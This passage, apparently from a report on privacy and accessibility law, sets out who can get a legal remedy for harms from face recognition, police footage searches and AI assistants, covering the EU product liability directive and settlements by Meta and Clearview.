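Venues have a clearer duty under Britain's Equality Act 2010, which requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers and lets those customers sue if they don't. A theatre that bans smart glasses might have to let a blind visitor use them to find a seat, perhaps on condition that the visitor takes them off during the show. Whether this is reasonable would depend on the privacy of other visitors and on whether staff could offer the same help.

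### Who can get a remedy?

Having a legal right is of limited use to someone who can't find out about the violation or reach the person responsible. The main harms compare as follows:

| Harm | Who can act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A company stores someone's face scan without permission | The person in Illinois or the EU, and regulators in many places | The company may have no money or no office within reach |
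| Police wrongly stop someone after a description search | The person, in court | They may never learn that a search led to the stop |
| A stranger works out someone's name or address from a photo | Police, if it leads to stalking or threats | The search itself leaves no trace for the victim |
| A dataset links to an abusive picture | Police and child-protection hotlines, which can get the source removed | Downloaded copies and trained models remain |
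| An online shop leaves its pictures undescribed | The customer or a regulator | Exemptions and the cost of a lawsuit |
| An assistant misreads a medicine label | The injured user | Proving that a defect in the product caused the injury |

The law described in the last row is about to change in the EU. Under a new directive on product liability, software counts as a product, and its maker must compensate people injured by a defect. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A blind user who took the wrong dose would still have to show that the assistant was defective, and the maker would point to its warning not to rely on it for medicines. He would also need evidence of what the assistant said, so he could be unable to prove his claim if the app keeps no history.

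Companies tend to obey the privacy laws that can cost them money. Meta, which has large assets in the United States, paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the Illinois act over face recognition in photos, and agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion in a similar case. Clearview's European fines are far smaller and reportedly remain unpaid. Police searches of footage by description have led to no comparable payments. The people in the footage seldom know that anyone searched for them. A law requiring police to tell them afterwards, once this could no longer harm an investigation, would give them a basis for a lawsuit.
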